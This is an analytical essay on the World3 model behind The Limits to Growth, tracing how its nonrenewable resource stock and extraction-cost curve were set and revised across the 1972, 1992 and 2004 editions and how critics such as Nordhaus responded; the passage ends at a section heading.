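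The technical report set the absolute limit at the entire mineral content of the earth's crust, but said that the capital and energy needed to extract each unit would become prohibitive long before anyone reached it. The stock in World3 is therefore the amount that people can extract with a tolerable amount of capital and energy, and better mining technology can raise it. The modelers replied that they had already counted this improvement. They sorted technologies by whether society had adopted them, and treated finding and mining lower-grade ore as an established practice already included in the model's relationships. They left recycling and pollution control as options to switch on, and left out discoveries that no one could yet imagine.

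The two sides differed mainly on this point. If the trillion units already include all the ore that future technology will open up, then the Sussex group counted the same progress twice. If they do not, World3 omits the process that has done most to keep minerals available. *The Limits to Growth* could not show which was true, because it set the stock at 250 times the use of 1970 instead of calculating it from a forecast of mining technology.

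The modelers also described their estimate of the resource stock inconsistently. In the 1972 book, they defended their conclusions by saying that they had chosen the most optimistic value wherever they were unsure. In the technical report, they called the reference run's limits, including the resource stock, "an intermediate position" between the ecological and technological extremes, which leaves room for a much larger stock. Donella Meadows was franker still in 1982, when she wrote that such estimates had to be "fairly uninformed" because no one really knew the planet's carrying capacity.

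She had a better answer to the sensitivity studies. Her team called a parameter sensitive only if changing it altered the policy they would recommend. She wrote that many changes might shift the world population in 2000 by 25 percent either way, but very few would make an unstable world stable. This is a sensible standard for a model meant to compare policies, but it does not answer Vermeulen and De Jongh's result, since their three changes did remove a collapse. One of their three parameters, the capital-output ratio, was also on her short list of structural assumptions that she found both dubious and sensitive enough to worry about. She objected to treating it as constant because that rules out diminishing returns to capital.

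### The 1982 review and the question of a fair test

In 1982 the US Congress's advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, reviewed the field of global modeling. Its report, *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy*, compares five global modeling studies without confirming or refuting their forecasts. The chapter *Major Global Modeling Studies* attributes World3's inability to expand its limits mainly to the assumption that technology cannot substitute for resources. It also repeats a critic's remark that World3's authors had assumed that limits existed and that the world would eventually reach them, leaving open only when and how.

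The comparison between models supports that remark. Researchers at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina built a model to show that all regions could meet people's basic needs. After reviewing the data of the time, they assumed unlimited resources at constant cost, and they found no physical barrier. In a model by Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel that included oil prices, rich economies declined catastrophically once the oil ran out if prices were low and fixed. If prices rose gradually, substitutes arrived in time and both buyers and sellers of oil did better. In these models, as in World3, the outcome for resources depended heavily on the modelers' assumptions about cost and substitution.

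OTA nevertheless reported that the five studies roughly agreed that population and physical capital cannot grow indefinitely on a finite planet without causing hunger and scarcity, but that no physical or technical obstacle prevents the world from meeting everyone's basic needs for the foreseeable future. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because OTA's list of shared conclusions closely follows the one in the 1982 book that Donella Meadows coedited. OTA said that resource availability might or might not be a problem on a global scale, and that regional crises, such as food shortages in South Asia, were far more likely than a global collapse.

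OTA also stated that modelers had no generally accepted tests of whether a model is realistic. By then the two sides agreed that modelers should publish their equations and let outsiders try to break them. Donella Meadows thought that the Sussex group and other critics had tested World3 more rigorously than her own team had, and she recommended giving every model to "its strongest ideological enemies for testing". She admitted that, with her own biases, she found most of the critics' tests meaningless, but said they had revealed features of the model that her team had not fully understood. The modelers at her conference also agreed that nobody should expect precise predictions from such models.

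The model's builders and its critics disagreed about what counts as failure. The *Limits to Growth* team held that World3 would fail if a reasonable change reversed its policy conclusions. They gave little weight to its match with the years from 1900 to 1975 because, as Donella Meadows wrote, such a match is not difficult to achieve. She also admitted that her team almost certainly knew too little to represent how the world would respond once historic trends reversed completely, as they do in a collapse. The critics set stricter tests. Nordhaus wanted evidence for each relationship in the model, and critics who ran sensitivity studies wanted its results to survive small errors in the numbers. Allen's *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (1975), a critique for the RAND Corporation, concluded that Forrester and Meadows had generally overstated their model's suitability as a policy tool.

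OTA accepted the authors' principle that one can judge a model only against a clear purpose, using wording from their 1982 book. But it also wanted impartial third parties to validate models, and suggested a new institute to promote such work. These standards could not determine the size of the resource stock in 1982, when the reference run was still on the flat part of the extraction-cost curve. The sensitivity studies also did not estimate how uncertain the results were when all the parameters could be wrong at once. Heath and colleagues made such an estimate in 2019 and found no earlier analysis of that kind.

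## The 1992 edition: what was changed and what was kept

In *Beyond the Limits*, Meadows, Meadows and Randers compared the 1972 runs of World3 with two decades of world statistics and adjusted the model. The new version, World3-91, ran in STELLA, a program in which the modeler draws stocks and flows on a screen, instead of the older simulation language DYNAMO. According to Wolfram, both programs use the same simple method by default to step through the simulated years, so the move alone should hardly have changed the results.

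### What the authors altered

The fullest account of the changes comes from a critic. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, read them out of a computer program that the authors sent him, because he found no description of the equations in their published writings. He lists seven, and gives old and new numbers only for the lifetime of land:

| What changed | Old value | New value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
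| Average lifetime of farmland | 6,000 years | 1,000 years | More erosion |
| Curve for farm output | No figures given | Slightly changed | Land had become more productive |
| Resource use at each level of output | Up to 7 units per person | Lower, no figures given | The economy used less material per unit of output |
| Industrial capital for pollution control | Not possible | Possible | None given |
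| Birth rates | No figures given | Lower | Population trends |
| Desired family size | No figures given | Lower | Population trends |
| Effect of health services on life expectancy | No figures given | Stronger | None given |

Wolfram's code for the 2004 version sets desired family size at 3.8 children, a value that may date from 1992. The chemist Natalia Tarasova counts eight changes, where Nordhaus counts seven, in her preface to the Russian edition of the 2004 book, *Пределы роста* by Meadows, Randers and Meadows (2014). She does not list them, so the difference may lie only in how they counted.

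Better yields, lower resource use, pollution control and smaller families all help the simulated world last longer, but the new, shorter lifetime for land does the opposite. Over a century, the old setting removes less than 2 percent of farmland and the new one almost 10 percent, before counting the extra erosion that World3 adds when farmers raise their yields. This change made farming more fragile, which was unnecessary if the only aim was to protect the model from its critics.

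Of the changes Nordhaus lists, only the lower curve for resource use directly affects the resource sector. His list includes no change to the initial resource stock or the extraction-cost curve, and the 2004 version of the run still starts from a trillion units. By 1992 there was new evidence that industry was using less material per unit of output and that mineral discoveries had replaced the reserves being mined. The 1992 edition included the material savings in the model but not the discoveries.

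They also treated the savings as a one-time reduction. The curve does not vary with time, as Nordhaus points out, so the simulated economy uses fewer resources at a given income than before, but that amount never falls further. If total use grows by 4 percent a year, a single cut of a quarter postpones depletion by only about seven years.

### Scenario 1

*Beyond the Limits* has 14 scenarios, two more than the first book. In Scenario 1, the new reference run, the world continues on its historical path without major policy changes. In this run, 80 percent of the resource stock remains in 1990, enough for 110 years at that year's rate of use. By 2020 industrial output has grown by 85 percent and population by 50 percent, and the rate of use has doubled. At that rate, the remaining stock would last only 30 years.

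These figures are enough to work out the state of the stock. The 1970 column in this table comes from the 1972 book, and the yearly use and the fraction remaining in 2020 are calculated from the authors' numbers:

| | 1970 | 1990 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of supply at the current rate | 250 | 110 | 30 |
| Fraction remaining | 0.95 | 0.80 | about 0.44 |
| Use per year (billion units) | 3.8 | 7.3 | 14.5 |

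When 44 percent of the initial resources remain, extraction takes about 16 percent of industrial capital, three times the share in 1990. The simulated economy therefore reaches the steep part of the extraction-cost curve shortly before 2020, much as in the 1972 run.

The number of years need not fall like this in the real world, because estimates of the stock can rise, as those for copper have since 1970. The 1992 revision of World3 could have let the stock grow for a time, as the Sussex group did in 1973.

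Resource depletion no longer ends growth by itself. Just after 2000, pollution starts to damage the land while erosion speeds up, and total food production falls after 2015. Farming then needs more investment at the same time as the resource sector, and industry gets what is left. According to Nordhaus, food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 percent over three decades, industrial output per person peaks around 2010, and population grows until about 2035 before falling by more than half. The peaks in industry and population come at about the same time as in the 1972 run, despite the revision.

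### The doubled stock and the sustainable world

The 1992 edition also includes a run that doubles the resource stock, the same change that defines Scenario 2 in the 2004 book. Nordhaus lists this run among the 1992 edition's tests, along with runs that remove the limits on pollution or double farm output.

Scenario 10, the future that *Beyond the Limits* favors, probably also starts from a doubled resource stock. People decide in 1995 to have two children per family and to stop raising their consumption once they reach roughly the European standard of the time. They also develop technologies that cut resource use per unit of output by 80 percent and pollution by 90 percent by 2100. Population levels off at just under 8 billion, and half of the original resources are still in the ground in 2100.

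That last figure does not fit a stock of one trillion units. If 800 billion remained in 1990 and 500 billion in 2100, the world could use only 300 billion in 110 years. The new technologies take 20 years to develop, and if use stayed at the 1990 rate until 2015, it would consume about 180 billion, leaving 1.4 billion a year for the rest of the century. But 8 billion people would need about 2.2 billion a year even if each used only a fifth as much as in 1990. With a stock of two trillion, the world could use 800 billion units over those 110 years, or 7.3 billion a year, the 1990 rate.

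If so, the contrast between Scenario 1 and Scenario 10 mixes the effect of better policies with the effect of a larger stock. Meadows and colleagues say that waiting 20 years to adopt the same policies makes collapse unavoidable, so even the doubled stock could not make up for a late start. By this reckoning, the deadline passed in 2015. Tarasova reports that Dennis Meadows decided against a 40-year edition because he thought every scenario with reasonable assumptions now ended in collapse.

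### Stronger conclusions

Meadows and colleagues repeated their three conclusions of 1972, said they were still valid, and strengthened each:

| 1972 | 1992 |
|---|---|
| If growth continues unchanged, it will reach its limits within a hundred years, probably followed by a sudden and uncontrollable decline. | People already use many resources, and produce many pollutants, faster than the planet can sustain. Without large cuts, food, energy use and industrial output per person will fall uncontrollably in the coming decades. |
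| People can change these trends and create a stable world that meets everyone's basic needs. | The decline is avoidable, but only if people abandon the policies that keep consumption and population growing and also quickly become far more efficient. |
| The sooner people start, the better their chances. | A sustainable society is technically and economically possible, and may be more desirable than constant expansion. It requires sufficiency and equity, and "maturity, compassion, and wisdom" as well as technology. |

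The claim that humanity had already passed its limits was new, and the authors later called it the main finding of the 1992 study. Unlike the other conclusions, it describes the present, so readers can check it against data without a model. World3 gives it little support. In Scenario 1, the resource stock in 1990 is still on the flat part of the extraction-cost curve, and pollution has only begun to rise significantly.

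*Beyond the Limits* cites soil erosion, shrinking forests, falling groundwater and the buildup of carbon dioxide as evidence that humanity had overshot the planet's limits. Almost all of these concern renewable resources or the planet's capacity to absorb waste. For ores and fuels, the book proposes that people use them no faster than they develop renewable substitutes, and says that the world had no adequate plan for doing so. Meadows and colleagues later chose the ecological footprint as a single measure of overshoot. It is the area of land needed to supply people with food, timber and other products and to absorb their emissions, and by that measure humanity was about 20 percent over the limit in 1999. The footprint does not measure how much ore is left, so it supports the claim of overshoot but not the model's assumption of a trillion units of nonrenewable resources.

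*Beyond the Limits* used the ozone layer as its example of a society that overshot a limit and then corrected itself. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve production, and in 1990 to end it by 2000. This shows that people can correct an overshoot, though in this case they took more than a decade to act and had to replace only one group of chemicals.

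Meadows and colleagues called their conclusions "a conditional warning, not a dire prediction", which is fair in that they stated the condition each time. But they also wrote that collapse was the most likely result if nothing changed, and that a world which ignored its limits would collapse within the next half century, or by about 2042. The 1972 deadline was about 2070, so they had moved it nearly three decades earlier, whereas forecasters who want to avoid being proved wrong usually move the date later.

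Some reviewers noticed that the first book's forecast was conditional. Seabright wrote in *Five Tools for Going Forward*, in the *London Review of Books*, that the book had forecast a mid-century collapse in living standards if the world did not change course drastically.

### The missing discussion of prices

Economists reviewing the new book mostly asked what its authors had learned from the criticism of the old one. Sanderson judged the 1992 model "virtually the same" as its predecessor. He called World3 an evolutionary dead end, since even its creators had not developed it in twenty years. He thought modelers had no reason to build on it because they could already see that it would produce growth or collapse depending on numbers that nobody knew. He expected them to learn more from models of particular regions, where they could measure the relationships.

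His sharpest complaint was about prices. He argued that growing scarcity should have raised resource prices, but they had generally fallen for a century, including from 1972 to 1992. He had hoped the authors would discuss this "failure of prediction, and possibly failure of understanding", but they did not. The omission is hard to excuse, because Donella Meadows had given three possible explanations for falling prices in a newspaper column only a year earlier.

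But the price record was more mixed than Sanderson suggested. Nordhaus divided the prices of fuels and minerals in the United States by hourly wages in manufacturing. By this measure the prices of oil and coal fell to between a fifth and a sixth of their 1880 level by 1970, and those of copper, iron ore, lead and zinc fell by about 2 percent a year over the century. After 1970 the decline stopped for every resource he studied except copper and molybdenum, and the price of zinc rose sharply. In the 1980s all the prices fell again except those of zinc and phosphorus. He concluded that the data showed no major turn toward scarcity, a weaker claim than that resources kept getting cheaper.

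Nordhaus also looked at output per hour of work in American mines and wells, which is closer to the physical measures that Donella Meadows preferred. From 1973 to 1989 it rose by 6.0 percent a year in copper mining and 4.3 percent in iron mining, against 0.7 percent in business outside farming. In oil and gas it fell by 3.5 percent a year. Nordhaus acknowledged that output per hour is an imperfect guide to cost, because mining uses a lot of capital. For metals, there is no sign in these figures that extraction was taking a growing share of the economy's effort, but World3 did not project such a rise until later. The decline in oil and gas was closer to the pattern that The Limits to Growth warned of.

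### Nordhaus's "Lethal Model 2"

Nordhaus wrote that the new version had "the same cast, plot, lines, and computerized scenery". He repeated his 1973 objections that the authors had not estimated their equations from data and had assumed away substitution and technological progress.

To show what these assumptions do, he built a much smaller model, in which output depends on labor, land, capital, resources and technology. He then identified conditions under which such an economy must stagnate or collapse. One is that technology does not improve and natural resources are "essential", meaning that each unit of output always needs some minimum amount of them. Output then eventually shrinks at the same rate as the resources. Land, population growth that follows income, and pollution that builds up to a catastrophic threshold can each produce a similar result. Doubling the resource stock changes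 none of these conditions, so he found it unsurprising that the book's tests also ended badly.

He then reversed the outcome by allowing steady technological progress and easier substitution. In this version, income per person grows as long as

h > (1 − labor share − capital share) × n + resource share × μ

where h is the yearly rate of technological progress, n is population growth, and μ is the fraction of the remaining resources used each year. Nordhaus set the labor share at 0.6, the capital share at 0.2 and the resource share at 0.1. With n at 1 percent and μ at 0.5 percent, progress must exceed 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25 percent a year. The historical rate in rich countries was 1 to 2 percent.

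Using World3's resource stock would barely change this result. In Scenario 1, the world has a 30-year supply left in 2020, so it uses 3.3 percent of what remains each year. That raises the threshold to about 0.53 percent, still well below the historical rate. The two models differ far more in whether other inputs can replace resources and whether technology keeps improving than in how much is in the ground.

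Nordhaus's model also makes a convenient assumption. His economy uses a fixed fraction of the remaining resources, so its yearly use falls from the first day while output grows. Real economies had used more material almost every decade. Nordhaus wrote that critics would be going too far if they called the pessimistic scenario impossible, and that a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". How easily one input can replace another and how fast technology improves have to be measured.

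For his own forecast, he compared expected output in 2050 with output in an imaginary world where resources stayed as plentiful as they were at current prices:

| Source of the drag | Output lost in 2050 | Slower growth, 1980–2050 (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3% | 0.155 |
| Other minerals | 2.0% | 0.029 |
| Land | 3.6% | 0.052 |
| Greenhouse warming | 2.0% | 0.029 |
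| Local pollution | 3.0% | 0.044 |
| Combined | 19.4% | 0.309 |

Growth in income per person would slow from 1.6 to about 1.3 percent a year. At that rate, income per person in 2050 would be almost two and a half times its 1980 level. In Scenario 1, by contrast, industrial output per person falls by about 4 percent a year after 2010, which would leave it at roughly a fifth of its peak by 2050.

Nordhaus stressed that these estimates rest on thin evidence. The figure for minerals extends a detailed study of copper to other metals, and the one for energy comes from a model he built in the 1970s. He left out tropical deforestation, plagues and the loss of genetic diversity. The method also assumes gradual scarcity, so it could not have detected the kind of collapse World3 describes.

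### Replies

The journal printed comments by two economists, who both largely agreed with Nordhaus. Robert Stavins repeated the error of treating the 1972 table of reserves as a forecast, and said that gold, silver, mercury, zinc and lead should have run out by then. But he also described a case in which overshoot and collapse makes sense. Some species cannot recover once their numbers fall below a minimum, because too few mates find each other. The passenger pigeon died out this way, although hunters did not shoot every bird. Stavins thought that minerals were safer because owners charge for them, while anyone can take fish or use clean air. His distinction fits *Beyond the Limits* better than he acknowledged, since the book's new evidence was mostly about forests, soils and the atmosphere.

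Martin Weitzman argued that spending on pollution control understates its full cost, because the cheapest way to protect the environment may be to grow more slowly. Under plausible assumptions, the full cost could be two or three times the spending. He did not think this would overturn Nordhaus's conclusion, but he was less certain about the distant future. He noted that ecologists find a limit to growth in every species they study, and that 19th-century economists had expected one for humans too.

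*Beyond the Limits* proposed that the world settle at an industrial output of $350 per person, which it compared to European living standards if societies also cut military spending and corruption. Nordhaus took industrial output to mean gross national product (GNP) and said the proposal would limit people to the living standard of Somalia or Chad. Dennis Meadows answered, in a reply that appears only in a footnote, that the figure referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus converted this to a GNP of about $1,900 per person in 1990, still only about an eleventh of the average in rich countries, and objected that the model did not include consumer goods as a quantity.

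Nordhaus did misread the unit. In World3, American industrial output in 1970 was about $1,600 per person, less than half of American GNP per person. But on that scale, $350 is about a fifth of the American level and only 50 percent above the 1970 world average. The comparison with Europe needed a better explanation than the authors gave.

Meadows and her colleagues had a stronger answer to the charge that they ruled out technological change. Scenario 10 cuts resource use per unit of output by 80 percent between about 2015 and 2100, or 1.9 percent a year for 85 years, so World3-91 could represent continuing progress. They treated that progress as something society must choose and pay for, while Nordhaus treated it as a trend already under way. His criticism applies to Scenario 1, in which society never makes that choice.

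In the 2004 book, Meadows and colleagues answered their critics more generally. They noted that the 1972 model's figures for population and food production in 2000 had been close to the actual ones, and said this showed that the model was not absurd, though it did not prove it right. They added that their main conclusion did not depend on the computer. It was that any system that tends to grow, has limits and responds to them late will sooner or later overshoot and collapse.

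Meadows and colleagues had been more careful in 1992, when they listed four ways in which a growing economy can approach its limits. Only one ends in collapse, when the response comes late and the damage is irreversible. In another, the economy keeps growing because its limits are far away "or growing faster than it is". The Sussex group and Nordhaus had said much the same about minerals.

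## The 2004 edition: a doubled stock beneath the policy scenarios

Critics had wanted World3's resource stock to grow as exploration and mining technology improved. In *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update*, which Jorgen Randers and Dennis Meadows finished after Donella Meadows died in 2001, the stock still never grows. But nine of the eleven scenarios, including every one in which the world adopts new policies, start with 2 trillion resource units. Scenario 1, the reference run, still starts with 1 trillion.

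### What changed in the program

World3-03 differs little from World3-91. In an appendix, Meadows and colleagues list four changes that affect the model's behavior. Three of them make the cost of new technology in the resource, pollution and farming sectors depend on the technology in use instead of the technology available.

The difference matters because new methods take 20 years on average to spread from the laboratory to the whole economy. If laboratories improve pollution control by 4 percent a year from 2002, the fastest rate the 2004 edition allows, the best methods could halve pollution per unit of output by 2020. By the edition's figures, however, the world's factories would have cut it by only 10 percent. World3-91 based the cost to society on the halving, whereas World3-03 bases it on the 10 percent. The simulated world can therefore afford more technology in the early decades,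 which makes the policy scenarios a little more hopeful.

The fourth change makes desired family size respond more strongly to high industrial output per person, so population grows less in runs where the world becomes rich.

The 2004 edition also adds two indicators that World3-03 calculates but that do not affect the rest of the model. The human welfare index averages scores for life expectancy, education and income, and rises from 0.2 in 1900 to 0.7 in 2000. The human ecological footprint is a version of the land measure that the authors use as evidence of overshoot. In 2000 it is 1.76 times its 1970 level, and the authors put the sustainable level at about 1.1 on the same scale.

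None of these changes alters the initial resource stock or the extraction-cost curve. The 2004 edition doubles the stock through settings chosen scenario by scenario and leaves the model's structure unchanged.

### The two changes in Scenario 2

Wolfram's *Scenario_2* gives three settings that turn Scenario 1 into Scenario 2. One raises the initial stock from 1 trillion to 2 trillion units. The other two bring in a cheaper extraction-cost curve: one supplies the new values, and the other tells the program to switch to them in 2002. The spare curve in Scenario 1 never comes into use, because Wolfram sets its switch to the year 4000. The columns below show the share of industrial capital needed to obtain resources:

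| Fraction remaining | Original curve (Scenario 1, and Scenario 2 until 2002) | Spare curve in Scenario 1 (never used) | Scenario 2 from 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the original curve, extraction costs start to rise when the world has used 40 percent of the stock. On the new one they start to rise at 80 percent. The effect on the amount of cheap material is larger than the word "doubled" suggests:

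| Stock and curve | Use before costs start to rise |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion, original curve | 400 billion units |
| 2 trillion, original curve | 800 billion units |
| 2 trillion, new curve | 1,600 billion units |

Each change doubles the amount, so together they quadruple it.

The switch has no immediate effect, because in 2002 about 86 percent of the larger stock is still in the ground, and at that level both curves put the cost at 5 percent of capital. The switch is also free and happens all at once, whereas the other technologies introduced in 2002 cost capital and take decades to spread.

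Meadows, Randers and Meadows disclosed the second change in *A Synopsis*, which says the scenario "further postulates" advances in extraction technology that postpone the rise in costs. The caption of the scenario's chart in the book says much the same. But the main text introduces the run by asking only what would happen if the stock were twice as large, and later users have tended to remember only that. *Clone of The World3-03 Model with Scenario Description*, Kratz's online copy of the model, which anyone can run, describes Scenario 2 only as a change in the stock from 1 trillion to 2 trillion. Someone who follows that description leaves extraction costs on the original curve and gets a different run.

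### Which scenarios use the larger stock

In describing the limits built into the model, Meadows and colleagues put the initial resource stock at more than 7,000 times what the world used in 1900, which is the 2-trillion figure. A footnote adds that Scenarios 0 and 1 start with half as much, the original amount. The doubled stock had become the default. The charts also use it, with a resource scale that runs to 2 trillion in every scenario, so the resource line in Scenario 1 starts halfway up.

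In the table, the added measures start in 2002 except in Scenarios 0 and 10.

| Scenario | Initial stock (trillion units) | Added measures | Cause and date of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Technology that improves without limit and costs nothing | No collapse; a shortage of workers ends industrial growth around 2080 |
| 1 | 1 | None | Extraction costs; industry falls from about 2020, population from about 2030 |
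| 2 | 2 | Cheaper extraction | Pollution; food production falls after 2030, population after about 2040 |
| 3 | 2 | Scenario 2 plus pollution control | Food shortage; welfare falls sharply in the 2080s |
| 4 | 2 | Scenario 3 plus higher crop yields | Soil erosion; food production falls from about 2070 |
| 5 | 2 | Scenario 4 plus protection against erosion | Costs of food, technology and extraction together; sharp decline after 2070 |
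| 6 | 2 | Scenario 5 plus resource-saving technology | Cost of the technologies; industry falls from about 2040, but without a collapse |
| 7 | 2 | Scenario 2 plus two children per family | Pollution; industry falls after 2040 |
| 8 | 2 | Scenario 7 plus a ceiling on industrial output per person | Pollution; long decline after 2040 |
| 9 | 2 | Scenario 8 plus the technologies of Scenario 6 | None by 2100 |
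| 10 | 2 | The same as Scenario 9, but from 1982 | None by 2100, with higher living standards |

Scenario 0 demonstrates that a model with absurd assumptions gives absurd results. Scenarios 3 to 6 start from Scenario 2 and add technologies one at a time. Scenarios 7 and 8 go back to Scenario 2 and limit family size and then consumption, and Scenario 9 combines the two sets of changes. Kratz lists the scenarios in the same order.

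The 2004 edition names Scenario 2 as its baseline for judging technologies and policies, which is the right comparison. Comparing Scenario 1 with Scenario 9 has the same flaw as the corresponding comparison in the 1992 edition, because the two runs differ in resources as well as policies.

Even with the doubled stock, the rising cost of working nearly exhausted deposits contributes to the decline after 2070 in Scenario 5. Since costs on the new curve rise only when less than a fifth of the stock remains, the simulated world must have used about 1.6 trillion units by then, which is more than Scenario 1's entire initial stock. Resource-saving technology removes that problem in Scenario 6, but the whole package of technologies raises capital costs by 20 percent by 2050 and 100 percent by 2090, and industry declines because of the expense.

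### The policies on the original stock

No scenario in the 2004 book tries the policies on the original trillion units. The authors' figures are detailed enough for a rough estimate of what would happen. In Scenario 1 a little over 70 percent of the stock remains in 2000, enough for 60 years at that year's rate, so the world uses about 12 billion units a year. In Scenario 9 population grows to nearly 8 billion, and the ceiling on industrial output per person is 10 percent above the average for 2000. The authors also give a schedule for how fast a technology can work if it improves by 4 percent a year and takes 20 years to spread. It reduces pollution per unit of output by 10 percent by 2020, 48 percent by 2040, 75 percent by 2060 and 95 percent by 2100, and they say that resource use can fall in a similar way. Putting these together gives:

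| Year | Use per year (billion units) | Fraction remaining of 1 trillion | Fraction remaining of 2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 2020 | 14 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 2040 | 9 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 2060 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 2100 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

With 2 trillion units, half the stock remains in 2100, and extraction costs stay low throughout. The 1992 edition reported the same share for its sustainable world. With 1 trillion units and the original cost curve, industry would start shrinking in the 2030s, because resource savings come too slowly to protect a stock that is already less than half full in 2020. The lower cost curve alone would only delay the decline until the second half of the century.

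The estimate is crude, since in the real program a shrinking industry would also use fewer resources. But the two columns differ so much that a more exact calculation would hardly close the gap. The most hopeful result in the book, in which the world acts in 2002 and nearly 8 billion people live well, appears to depend on the doubled stock.

Doubling the resource stock does not prevent collapse in Scenario 2, but it helps the economy survive in Scenario 9. This makes the doubling harder to describe as a defense of the authors' pessimism. If they had kept the original stock of one trillion for the policy runs, they would probably have had to tell readers in 2004 that it was already too late.

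The policy runs of 1972 made different assumptions. In the runs that relied on technology to continue growth, *The Limits to Growth* assumed that nuclear power would double exploitable resources and make large-scale recycling possible, cutting the use of new material per unit of output to a quarter of its 1970 level. The policies listed for the "Stabilized World Model" include the same cut but no larger stock.

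That world could manage with a trillion units because its cut in resource use came early and all at once, in 1975, when the model's economy was using a little under 5 billion units a year. A quarter of that rate, about 1.2 billion units a year, would use 150 billion by 2100 and leave more than three-quarters of the original stock. Even at twice that rate, more than 60 percent would remain. On the 2004 schedule, savings reach the same level only in about 2060, and they apply to a much larger economy.

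So the 2004 edition assumed a larger resource stock and a more realistic pace at which people could learn to use less of it. The comparison gives some support to the claim, repeated in 2004, that each decade of delay leaves fewer options. The sustainable scenario in the 1972 edition did not depend on a lucky guess about how much was in the ground.

### The evidence for a factor of two

*Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* introduces Scenario 2 by asking what would happen if the real stock were half the assumed figure, double it, or ten times as large, and says that a computer model is the right tool for such questions. It does not present the 2 trillion in Scenario 2 as an estimate. It says that the relative likelihood of Scenarios 1 and 2 depends on the true size of undiscovered deposits, which nobody knows or can know. It later says that its assumptions about new deposits may be too low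 or too high, but were meant to be plausible given the available data.

Doubling the stock is a simple way to test whether the result depends on it, and needs no further justification for that purpose. Using the doubled stock as the basis for nine scenarios needs more justification, which the agnostic answer does not provide. Wolfram's software library, rather than the authors, calls the doubling reasonable because estimates of available resources had risen repeatedly in recent decades. Those rising estimates support a larger stock, but not any particular size.

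Meadows and colleagues acknowledged that the ratio of known oil and gas reserves to production had risen between 1970 and 2000 because of discoveries and new appraisals of old fields. But they expected oil production to peak, probably within a decade, and gas production to peak within 50 years. World oil production was still rising in the mid-2010s.

The US Geological Survey's world petroleum assessment of 2000, the most thorough geological study of fuels then available, estimated that about 3 trillion barrels of conventional oil could ever be recovered, including some 0.7 trillion already produced. Most estimates from around 1970 had been closer to 2 trillion, so the estimated total had grown by about half.

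World3's resource stock is not measured in barrels, but one can compare it with the 3 trillion barrels of oil by how long each would last at the 1970 rate of use. By 1970 the world had burned about a quarter of a trillion barrels and was using about 17 billion a year, so the rest would have lasted about 160 years.

| Supply | Years from 1970 at 1970 rates of use |
|---|---|
| World3, original stock | 250 |
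| World3, doubled stock | 500 |
| Conventional oil, as estimated in 2000 | about 160 |
| Copper, as estimated in 1970 | about 205 |
| Copper, as estimated in 2015 | about 700 |
| Coal, reserves already known in 1970 | 2,300 |

The petroleum assessment therefore does not support a doubling. It falls short even of the original 250 years, although it leaves out tar sands and shale oil, which would lengthen the supply considerably. Copper supports more than a doubling, but the assessment behind the figure of 700 years came a decade after the book. Coal could justify almost any choice of stock.

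Because World3 puts all these materials into one pool, the right size for the pool depends on how each material is weighted, which geological surveys cannot determine. If coal can replace oil cheaply, 500 years is a cautious estimate. If it cannot, an economy that runs on oil might be in trouble while the stock in World3 is still nearly full. The evidence available in 2004 made a larger stock than the original plausible, particularly for metals, but the factor of two was a convention.

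The cheaper extraction-cost curve has less evidence behind it. To support the curve's general shape, Meadows and colleagues print a chart of the energy needed to produce a ton of iron or aluminum from ores of different grades. They use energy as a proxy for capital because mining capital is hard to measure. The energy needed rises steeply as the ore gets poorer, which is good evidence that the curve should bend upward somewhere. But the chart's horizontal axis is ore grade, while World3 uses the fraction of the total stock remaining. Converting one to the other requires knowing how much metal the earth holds at each grade. The chart is equally compatible with a bend after 40 percent of the stock is gone and a bend after 80 percent, and the choice between them affects the supply of cheap material as much as doubling the stock does.

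### When the authors added the doubled run

Many recent readers know Scenario 2 as "BAU2", a second version of business as usual, through the work of Gaya Herrington, a sustainability researcher who serves on a Club of Rome commission. In *The Limits to Growth model*, Herrington (2022) wrote that this scenario was added "to the later version" to answer the criticism that resources had proved more abundant than people estimated in the 1970s.

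In 1972, *The Limits to Growth* already included a run with twice the resource stock, to test its own uncertain estimate, so it is wrong to say that the run was invented to cope with evidence from the following decades. The mistake is easy to make when working, as Herrington did, from the scenarios of the 2004 book, where the run has its own number and a prominent place.

The mistake is also unfair to the authors, because a doubled stock introduced only after resources had proved abundant would look like an attempt to rescue the model. The original book already included a doubled stock, so they had said in advance what they expected if their figure was too low.

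Her account still has some merit. By 2004 Meadows and colleagues had combined the larger stock with a lower extraction-cost curve, and the run that used it had gone from a side case to the basis for the policy scenarios. Those changes did come later, and it would be natural for modelers to make them after hearing for thirty years that minerals were plentiful. But Meadows and colleagues do not give that as their reason. When they name the most common criticisms of World3, they include the charge that it underestimated technology and the free market, but do not mention the size of the stock.

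Herrington also describes the original business-as-usual scenario as resting on historical averages "without any assumptions". But its stock of 1 trillion units is as much an assumption as the 2 trillion in the other run. Historical averages could not supply the number, because the record up to 2000 fits both. Calling the original run assumption-free makes the doubled stock look like an addition to the facts, when the authors had to choose a figure for both runs.

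Scenario 2 differs from the 1972 run, which kept the original extraction-cost curve and so had only half as much cheap material.

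## What doubling the stock does inside the model

Doubling the initial resource stock adds a trillion units to World3, about three and a half times what the simulated world uses in the 20th century. Yet in the 2004 version of the run, industry grows for only about 20 years longer, according to Wolfram. The gain is small partly because of exponential growth, and pollution accounts for the rest.

### How long a stock lasts when use grows

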